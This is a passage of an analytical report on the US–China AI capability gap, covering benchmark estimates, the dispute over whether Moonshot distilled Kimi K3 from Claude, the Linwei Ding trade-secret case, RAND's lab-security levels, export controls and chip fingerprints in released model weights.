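Some commentators went further and said China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on rankings from Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had already called the gap "effectively closed" in April because the best American model led by only 2.7%. But converting a percentage lead into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. The average gap on the ECI in early 2026 was eight points,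 as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which skills are tested. K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631 in Arena's ranking for building web pages, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By the usual conversion, people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, and on that benchmark it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which helps explain why K3 scores so well there. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks was even more favourable to K3, with 24 on vision or agents and none on hacking. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the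 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro is vary with the evaluation. AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind across five fields. The ECI supports CAISI's estimate. V4-Pro scores 149.1, just below GPT-5, which scores 150 and came out more than eight months earlier.

Sampling error is large too. The 90% interval for K3's preliminary ECI runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Publicly available American models first passed the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the interval corresponds to a gap of roughly three to seven months. Lambert's range, the AISI range and both of Epoch's averages fall within those three to seven months, and they disagree less than the headlines about them do.

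The measured gap also grows until a better Chinese model comes out. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a paper from November, lists K3 with a revised ECI of 157.4, ahead of every other Chinese model it tested, including GLM-5.3 (155.6) and the September version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max (155.1). On Epoch's May scores, GPT-5.4 Pro was within a point of that score, and OpenAI did not release anything clearly better until 23 April. By Epoch's daily method, China was therefore 2.8 months behind on the day K3 came out. If no better Chinese model had appeared by 1 December, the gap would have grown to 7.3 months. Commentators tend to measure the gap on the day of a big Chinese release, when it is smallest.

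All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. How long China will need to reach today's American level may matter more for policy. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it did not put on general sale. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 and projects that Chinese models will reach this score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, which is about twice the backward-looking gap.

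### A steady gap fits every explanation

As the formula for the lead showed, a steady gap can arise without any copying. Each source of progress has its own delay. Chinese companies that steal American methods trail by the time it takes to steal a method and train a model with it. Companies that distill another model have to wait until that model goes on sale. A company that relies on published research has to wait for publication, and one that invents everything itself but has fewer chips reaches each level of capability later. Any of these delays, or a mixture of them, could produce a gap of about six months.

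Bayes' rule makes the problem precise:

odds of copying after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if copying) / P(evidence if invention)

A steady benchmark gap between US and Chinese models is about as likely if Chinese progress comes mainly from copying as if it comes mainly from invention, so it should hardly change anyone's view of which is the main cause.

A shrinking gap isn't much more informative, because it could come from better distillation, more chips or better Chinese research. American companies could also be withholding their strongest models, which scaling01 thinks is the most likely reason for K3's apparent catch-up. A comparison is strong evidence for copying or invention only if it involves something that would be much harder for a copier than for an inventor, or the reverse.

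### Comparisons that could separate them

One candidate is performance on held-out tests, whose questions developers have never seen. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were held out, and an anonymous commenter on *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noted that DeepSeek V4 trailed by the most on these two. The commenter thought DeepSeek had probably tuned the model to public benchmarks, but added that a less charitable reader might distrust tests that only the US government can run. Epoch AI also finds that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

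A weak result on new questions is consistent with distillation, since a student model can imitate its teacher's answers without learning the skill that produced them. But models from a company that did all its own research and then trained hard for the public tests would show the same weakness. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures averaged five percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between Chinese and American developers. Held-out tests are better for checking whether Chinese models are as capable as their public scores suggest than for explaining how they were developed.

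Models that are never sold offer a cleaner test, because nobody can distil them through customer accounts. If Chinese companies matched such a model as quickly as they match the others, distillation would not be necessary for keeping pace, although theft and invention would both remain possible. Mythos Preview would be the natural test case, except that Chinese companies could instead distil Fable 5, which Anthropic does sell. Fable 5 has almost the same ECI (160), and scaling01 thinks Anthropic probably distilled it from Mythos. The comparison still works for abilities that Fable 5's safeguards keep from customers, especially hacking.

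The order in which methods appear also helps identify their source. If a Chinese company publishes a method before any American company has published it or shipped a product that hints at it, the method didn't come from public diffusion or distillation. It could still have been stolen from an American company that had kept it secret. Outsiders can't check this, but the American company could compare the Chinese paper with its own unpublished work and look for shared details that serve no purpose, such as an odd choice of settings. Such details would suggest copying, because two teams working independently may well reach the same good idea but seldom make the same arbitrary choices.

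Kimi Delta Attention, named after Moonshot's Kimi models, shows that an invention can have mixed origins. A standard language model compares each new word with all earlier ones, so long texts take a lot of memory. Delta attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size. At each step the model corrects errors in what this memory predicts and lets some of the older content fade. Moonshot introduced its version in October 2025 as a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia had published the year before. *Complex KDA* (2026), by academics with German, Swiss and European funding, analyses and extends Moonshot's version. Lab security could not have affected any of this, because the basic idea reached Moonshot through published research, Moonshot developed the refinement itself, and both are now public.

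### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled the model from Claude Fable 5. He cited government information that he did not publish. He may be right, since Anthropic can see who queries its models and could have shared its records with the government. But outsiders cannot check his claim, and the public evidence that Moonshot distilled from Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it used Fable 5 specifically.

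K3 sometimes calls itself Claude, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has analysed. If a developer trains a model on large numbers of Claude's answers, Claude will give its name in some of them, unless the developer filters those out. The name could also have entered K3's training data innocently, either from the open web, as may have happened with ChatGPT's name and DeepSeek's early models, or from a public dataset that someone else had made with Claude. K3 is therefore more likely to call itself Claude if Moonshot distilled Claude, but it could plausibly do so even if Moonshot didn't.

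The habit also can't show which Claude model K3 learned from. Kimi K2.5 was already calling itself Claude in January 2026, as Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports. Fable 5 did not go on sale until June. Moonshot may have reused the older data or trained K3 on answers from K2.5.

#### Did Moonshot have time?

The main argument for Moonshot is timing. Fable 5 launched on 9 June, 37 days before K3. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government then temporarily put export controls on the model after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards. Fable 5 returned to the market only about 15 days before K3's release. Moonshot must have started training a model of K3's size well before June, so most of that training can't have used Fable 5's answers.

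Fifteen days would have been enough for a late round of distillation, though. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the four billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models come to 400,000 exchanges, or about 27,000 a day for 15 days. A network of 24,000 accounts, the size Anthropic has reported, could do that with about one exchange per account per day. Moonshot would still have had to train on the answers and test the result before 16 July, which would have been tight but possible. Any answers it collected between Fable 5's launch and the export controls would have given it a head start.

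A company can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation. Grades take far fewer tokens than full answers, and they wouldn't teach K3 to call itself Claude.

The timing of K3's release counts against the claim that Fable 5 explains K3, but hardly at all against the claim that Claude helped. Opus 4.8 had been on sale for seven weeks when K3 came out, and older Claude models for much longer. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of "extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces", the written steps by which the model works towards an answer. If the accusation is true, Moonshot had been collecting material from Claude for months before it released K3.

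#### Strengths and weaknesses

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the program, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder argues that these results support the accusation that Moonshot trained K3 by distillation. On this account, Fable 5's safeguards limit help with hacking, so a model trained on its answers would pick up its coding skills but not its hacking skills.

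This explanation doesn't account for K3's weakness at hard mathematics, since Fable 5 has no reason to refuse mathematical questions. The weakness is also older than Fable 5. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Moonshot may instead be worse at training models for long, difficult problems, which takes a lot of compute. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on both hacking tests, so it isn't especially weak at hacking by Chinese standards. These results raise the probability of distillation slightly at most.

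K3 did, however, outrank every American model on Arena's list for web pages, which it couldn't have done by imitation alone. Moonshot must have added something, perhaps by training K3 directly on people's preferences for some designs over others. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. He has a point about web pages, but the ranking doesn't show where K3's broader abilities come from.

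#### Size and trend

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion and used 37 billion at a time. Larger models are usually better, so some of K3's improvement comes from its size rather than from Claude. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute for American models, as it might have if K3 were a cheap copy.

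Size doesn't rule out distillation, however. A developer first trains a large base model on text and can then refine it with a teacher model's answers, and large student models lose less of the teacher's ability than small ones. K3's size is good evidence that Moonshot spent heavily on its own training run, but little evidence of what data it used in the later stages.

K3 scored close to Moonshot's existing trend, which is another argument against a sudden boost from Fable 5. scaling01's trend line for Moonshot rises by 13.8 ECI points a year and reaches about 155.0 in mid-July. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, but it should have been well above the line if Fable 5 had transformed the model. The November score of 157.4 is 2.4 points above the line, which puts K3 about two months ahead of the trend. That is still a small jump, well within the original margin of error, though Fortune reports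 that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027.

But the trend line doesn't show what Moonshot could do alone, because earlier Kimi models may also have learned from Claude. If they did, a model that stays on the line may depend on Claude as much as its predecessors did. So the trend makes a special contribution from Fable 5 less likely, but it doesn't make the longer-running accusation of distillation any more or less likely.

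The most plausible account is that Moonshot built a very large base model with its own and published methods, then used answers from Claude somewhere in the later training. Fable 5 may have contributed at the end. The chips Moonshot used are a separate question, but the base model must have needed a great many.

### What a developer's own report can prove

Moonshot's technical report on K3 is the company's own account of how it built the model. Such reports are more useful when the developer also releases the weights, because outsiders can then check much of the design. They can count the parameters, see how the parts fit together and measure how much memory the model needs for a long text. Other researchers can also test whether a new method works as the developer claims by building a small model with it.

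They can't check where an idea came from. A report may fully describe a real method but omit that someone learned of it from a former colleague at an American company. The training data are even harder to verify, since developers rarely release them and the weights contain no list of sources. A company that had broken Anthropic's terms of service would be unlikely to admit it in its report, so the lack of any mention of Claude is almost no evidence that Claude wasn't used. The report can therefore show that Moonshot is capable of serious engineering, which counts against the idea that K3 is merely a copy, but it can't show that K3 would have been as good without Claude.

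That last question matters most for policy, and nobody has published an answer. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation is generally worth as much as having four times the chips. If that was true for K3, then at the fivefold and threefold growth rates of the earlier example, Moonshot would have needed about six more months to reach the same level without Claude. If Claude's answers were worth only 1.5 times the chips, it would have needed less than two more months. Moonshot could find out by repeating the later training without Claude's answers and comparing the two models. American companies could run a similar experiment on an open Chinese base model, training one copy with Claude's answers and another without them.

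## What cases of theft and copying show about lab security

Court files and companies' account records contain names, dates and documents, so they are more direct evidence of how much American know-how Chinese developers have taken than benchmark scores, which can't settle the question. They also show how the material got out, and so which kinds of security might have prevented this.

### The Linwei Ding case

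Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages.

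The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run its models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list doesn't include model weights or the recipes for training particular models.

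Ding planned to use the files in China. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. That November he circulated a company document describing a plan to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

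Nothing in the case connects the files to a Chinese model. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises the defence's sentencing memo, which quotes the judge, Vince Chhabria, as finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started. The defence chose the passage, but it is unlikely to have misquoted the judge in a memo addressed to him.

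In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, leaving the trade secret counts in place. The evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023, months after the uploads, and prosecutors had not connected that wish to the thefts.

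On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The sanctions on his company date from October and cover five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

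The Ding case is weak evidence that theft drives Chinese progress, but stronger evidence that the files were easy to take. Ding uploaded them for almost a year and still had them 19 months after he started, nearly three times the average time gap between American and Chinese models.

A more capable recipient might have benefited from the files, though from some more than others. A chip design is of little use to a company that can't find a factory to make the chip, and American controls on chipmaking machines are meant to make one hard for Chinese companies to find. The software for coordinating thousands of chips may have been more useful, since a company could adapt the ideas to whatever chips it had.

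### How distillation helps, and where it doesn't

A dishonest customer can distill a lab's model by training another model on its answers, without an intruder or a disloyal employee. How much the answers help depends on when in training the customer uses them.

Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it, first by having it imitate good solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then by having it attempt problems itself and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model in this process. A developer can get the stronger model to write new training material for either phase, reveal its step-by-step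 reasoning for the model being trained to imitate, clean errors and duplicates out of existing data, or grade the trained model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Imitation is the simplest of these. During fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next word of the teacher's answer | the question and the answer so far)

The loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability to the words the teacher produced. A company that distils its own model can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the words it might have produced. These probabilities contain more information than the words alone, which are usually all an outside customer gets.

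Abilities that are visible in an answer transfer well. A worked solution to a mathematics problem shows the method, and the developer can check solutions and discard the wrong ones before training. Long tasks transfer less well because small errors accumulate. A student model that copies each step of its teacher's work correctly 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task without error in 82% of attempts, but a 200-step task in only 13%. A strong teacher model seldom makes the student's mistakes, so its answers contain few examples of how to recover from them. The student learns to recover by making its own attempts in reinforcement learning, which uses the developer's own compute.

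A teacher model can still help at that stage by grading answers. Anyone can check that 1 + 2 = 3, in CNAS's example, but it takes a very capable grader to tell whether a model has converted an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature intact. Developers cannot distil an ability that never appears in the teacher's answers, either because nobody asked the right questions or because safeguards block the answers.

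CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and coding than on abstract puzzles, which is roughly what this account of distillation predicts. The pattern might also arise because Chinese companies with limited resources concentrated on the skills customers pay for. CNAS concedes that outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

### The reported campaigns

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It counted about 24,000 false accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert estimated that the exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning of R1.

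| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 120 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |

The table is calculated as if exchanges were equally long at all three companies, which they probably weren't. Even so, it casts doubt on CNAS's statement that an equal third of the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". A third would be eight to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek, whose success started the public argument, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges.

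Anthropic's figures cover only what it detected on its own service. Google has described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to extract its models' reasoning, but it did not say who was behind it. OpenAI has reported similar activity to a House committee.

According to these companies, the distillers spread their requests across many accounts and used resellers, who mixed the requests with ordinary customers' traffic and replaced accounts as providers closed them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

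### How much it matters

CNAS argues that distillation lets Chinese developers make faster and larger gains than they could alone. Part of its evidence is the effort they put into it, since it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market to go to such trouble for nothing. That's reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the gains are large, because the effort cost little. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 150 billion to 400 billion tokens cost $1.5 million to $4 million. A company that spends far more on training would pay that for a modest improvement.

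CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has written that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. China also has few firms like the American ones that sell expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning. American models are an obvious alternative source of such material, although Chinese developers could be producing more of it in-house than outsiders realise.

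Lambert, who worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that builds open models, was more sceptical in an essay published the day after Anthropic's accusation, *How Much Does Distillation Really Matter for Chinese LLMs?* He accepts that Chinese companies distil American models and that it helps them, but thinks the effect is overstated. In his view, DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was too small to have made much difference to a frontier model. Training a model on another model's answers also takes skill, because a given model doesn't always learn most from the strongest model's answers. The growth of reinforcement learning supports his argument, since it trains a model on its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

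Lambert's argument is most convincing for DeepSeek, while CNAS's is most convincing for MiniMax, which reportedly took enough data to supply much of a post-training programme. But DeepSeek may have benefited indirectly, because once one Chinese company has distilled Claude and released its own model's weights, other companies can distil that model freely. CNAS adds that American data centres generated the distillers' training data, which left the distillers' own scarce chips free for other work.

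Neither side has measured the effect, because comparing training runs with and without distilled data would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, by CNAS's estimate. The value of stopping distillation depends heavily on the size of that effect. If distillation helps as much as having four times the chips, as the Institute for Progress estimates, and better defences reduced that to twice the chips, the American lead would grow by 3.1 months at the growth rates used earlier, as much as it would from halving China's chips. If distillation helps only as much as having 1.5 times the chips, and defences reduced that to 1.2 times, the lead would grow by one month.

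Even the smaller gain may be hard to get. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of MiniMax's exchanges, MiniMax would still have collected 12 billion to 33 billion tokens, two to five times as much as R1's fine-tuning data. It would also presumably have kept the most useful questions.

### Who supplies the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with the Chinese companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. CNAS doesn't sell AI models, but it relies heavily on those three companies' reports. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, funded the CNAS study, and CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control. Lambert also has a stake, because the Allen Institute used distillation to develop its own model, Olmo 3, and a broad crackdown could make such work harder. The accused companies have a strong incentive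 to deny breaking Anthropic's terms.

Prosecutors' statements need the same care. In January an FBI official called the Ding verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but by the end of August there was no such conviction.

A bigger problem is that the known cases leave out thefts that nobody detected. If investigators catch one theft in ten, the true total is about ten times the number of known cases, and if they catch half, it is twice that number. Nobody knows the rate, but it must depend on the thief's skill. Ding kept Google's secrets in a Google Cloud account, which an intelligence service would be unlikely to do. Clumsy thieves are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases, and they are also the least likely to have given China anything useful.

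Detecting a theft doesn't show that it mattered, either. American law punishes people for taking trade secrets whether or not they use them, so prosecutors don't need to show that anyone benefited. In distillation cases, the provider can't see what the student model learned, even though it can count every exchange.

### RAND's security levels

Past cases can't show how much has leaked, so companies have to decide which attackers they want to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a framework for protecting algorithmic secrets with five levels, each designed to defeat one class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, and a company also has to protect its model weights to an appropriate level.

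| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten criminals working for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
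| 4 | 100 people with state backing working for a year | Up to $10 million | Networks with no outside connection, two-person access, travel and publication rules | Reshapes the organisation |
| 5 | 1,000 people with state backing working for years | Up to $1 billion | Government-style clearances, no remote work, housing on site | Security takes priority over keeping work going |

The levels rest on expert judgement, not on tests against real attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and compared how feasible they thought each attack was with how well they thought each defence would work. RAND published the framework in July 2026, more than a year after the workshop, and AI companies' systems may have changed in that time.

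The framework lists 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a secret, in nine categories that include hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. Most come from an earlier RAND study of model weights. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation, learning them from former employees and reading them over someone's shoulder. The specialists considered attacks through people the most serious threat. They also thought that even amateurs could use several of the vectors, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

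#### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

A model's weights are a large file that a company can keep on a few servers, and the second security level in RAND's earlier study already requires keeping them off laptops. Over a connection limited to 100 megabits a second, a thief would need nearly three days to copy three terabytes. A company can look for a transfer of that size or slow the connection further, but these measures don't protect an idea that can be explained in two sentences.

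Researchers also need to work directly with ideas, which they seldom need to do with the weight file. A training method may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, so an attacker can go after whichever is easiest to get. A valuable idea can also be small enough to pass on in conversation. Workshop participants thought an idea like the transformer design, one of the most important in the field, could leak through a chat at a party.

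A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model and will go out of date. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The method could easily be worth more than the weights to a Chinese AI company with a good supply of rented chips.

#### What the levels would have stopped

Level 3, which covers insiders, would have made Ding's thefts difficult. Its measures include software that scans for confidential data leaving the company, restrictions on copying text and capturing screens, and systems that flag unusual behaviour by staff. Even level 2 would have limited sensitive research to the teams that needed it. Level 2 also forbids sending sensitive methods over insecure channels, so the intruder who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 would have found less.

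The known thefts therefore support adopting levels 2 and 3, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier companies could start implementing now. They provide no direct evidence for levels 4 and 5, but the operations those levels are meant to stop are the least likely to appear in court. A small number of convictions is therefore little reassurance for a company with a secret that a state badly wants. According to the framework, the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year.

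#### What strict security costs

Level 4 security makes ordinary research harder. Staff working on protected methods have no wireless internet in secure areas and may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. They have to report certain relationships and submit publications for review. The company also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. An AI company can run its own assistant internally, but an assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another.

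At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is a serious handicap in a field where progress often comes from combining methods from different areas, such as data and training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention travel restrictions and possible living quarters on site. Some of the facilities would take years to build, so a company that waits for an important breakthrough before deciding on level 5 won't have it in time. Requiring clearances or an equivalent would also shrink the pool of people the company could employ on that work.

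The framework doesn't quantify the lost speed. The specialists mostly agreed that strict security is expensive and that weaker security wouldn't stop a determined state, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential. Each group may be generalising from the attackers it has dealt with.

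### Lab security is three decisions

Weights, secrets and public access to models need different defences, and a company can reasonably protect some more strongly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Strong protection for weights is comparatively worthwhile because it burdens only the fairly few people who handle the file, and it also protects some secrets, since weights can reveal part of how a developer made the model.

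Applying the same strictness to secrets across a whole company would cost much more, so it makes sense to reserve level 4 for the few methods that look valuable and hard to reinvent, and to apply levels 2 and 3 to everything else.

Neither choice does much to prevent distillation, because compartments cannot protect answers that the company sells to the public. The company can defend against distillation by deciding who may buy access, monitoring what they do with it and, in the extreme case, not selling the model at all.

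To detect distillation, an AI provider can look at what a customer asks, who the customer claims to be, where the requests come from and how they change over time. According to CNAS, resellers can disguise everything except the questions. But a question that helps train a coding model may look exactly like one from a programmer. Many customers also reach Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, which promises them privacy, so Anthropic may see little of that traffic. If distillers split their requests among several AI providers, each sees only part of the pattern.

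Companies can put the fragments together by sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has begun helping its members do this, but xAI was not a member when CNAS published its report in June. CNAS wants the forum to admit xAI and American resellers and to build a shared database of coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, like the one technology companies use for terrorist content. Competitors who discuss which customers to refuse risk violating antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS therefore asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share signals about suspicious requests if they leave out the content of those requests.

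#### The June 2026 access order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 by ordering Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. The department later lifted the order.

The order applied to people based on their nationality, regardless of location. Read literally, "foreign nationals" includes a customer in London, a French student in Boston and an Indian researcher on Anthropic's staff. Ordinary export law does not automatically exempt employees either. If an employer in California shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country (a "deemed export"), and the employer may need a licence.

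But ordinary export law does not count permanent residents, or people the United States has granted asylum or refugee status, as foreign persons. The effect on Anthropic's research therefore depends on whether the order kept those exceptions. Without them, it would have applied to every employee who wasn't a US citizen, rather than just to staff on temporary visas and foreign staff abroad.

An order restricting access to a model by nationality is a poor defence against distillation, because a distiller can buy an account in someone else's name. Few providers can check the citizenship of every user, so the safest way to comply may be to withdraw the model from everyone. Withdrawal stops distillation, but only for as long as the company can do without the revenue.

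Nationality also doesn't reliably predict which employees will steal. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, so under the ordinary definition he would have kept his access.

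## What chip records show about export controls

A company with no chips to train on can do little with stolen methods or distilled answers. American export controls are meant to keep the best chips away from Chinese companies, but for years outsiders had to rely on officials and journalists to learn how well the controls worked. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The official would not say how the government knew.

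On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, analysed the weights of models released by Chinese companies. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group contain numerical patterns that match Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, the previous generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H200.

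### How weights can identify a chip

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A generator called Philox calculates them from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A graphics chip divides the job among many parallel workers, each of which fills evenly spaced positions. With W workers, the first one fills positions

1, 1 + W, 1 + 2W, ...

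Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 share it.

On a real chip, W is the number of processing units (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors) times the number of threads each unit can run. Hopper chips have 132 units, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 2,048 threads per unit for both generations, so W is 270,336 for Hopper and 303,104 or 311,296 for Blackwell. Recovering the seed and the spacing reveals which group of chips produced the numbers, but not which chip within it.

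Training overwrites most of these starting values, but some survive. For instance, a language model has a row of weights for every symbol it can read, and a symbol that never appears in the training data may keep its original row. Other weights retain a fainter statistical trace. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search.

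A search that large is bound to turn up coincidences. The best of N chance results typically lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from the average, which is 7.7 for six trillion tries, and DePue's statistical model gives about 8. His strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, so coincidence isn't a plausible explanation.

He also ran the software on physical chips. DeepSeek had used the same seed for its V3 and V4-Flash models, so a difference in seed could not affect the comparison. An H100 reproduced the surviving values in V3, and a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from V4-Flash. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and the values no longer matched when he changed the seed by one.

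| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a physical Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows matched exactly |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | All 13 rows tested matched |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None reported |
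| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

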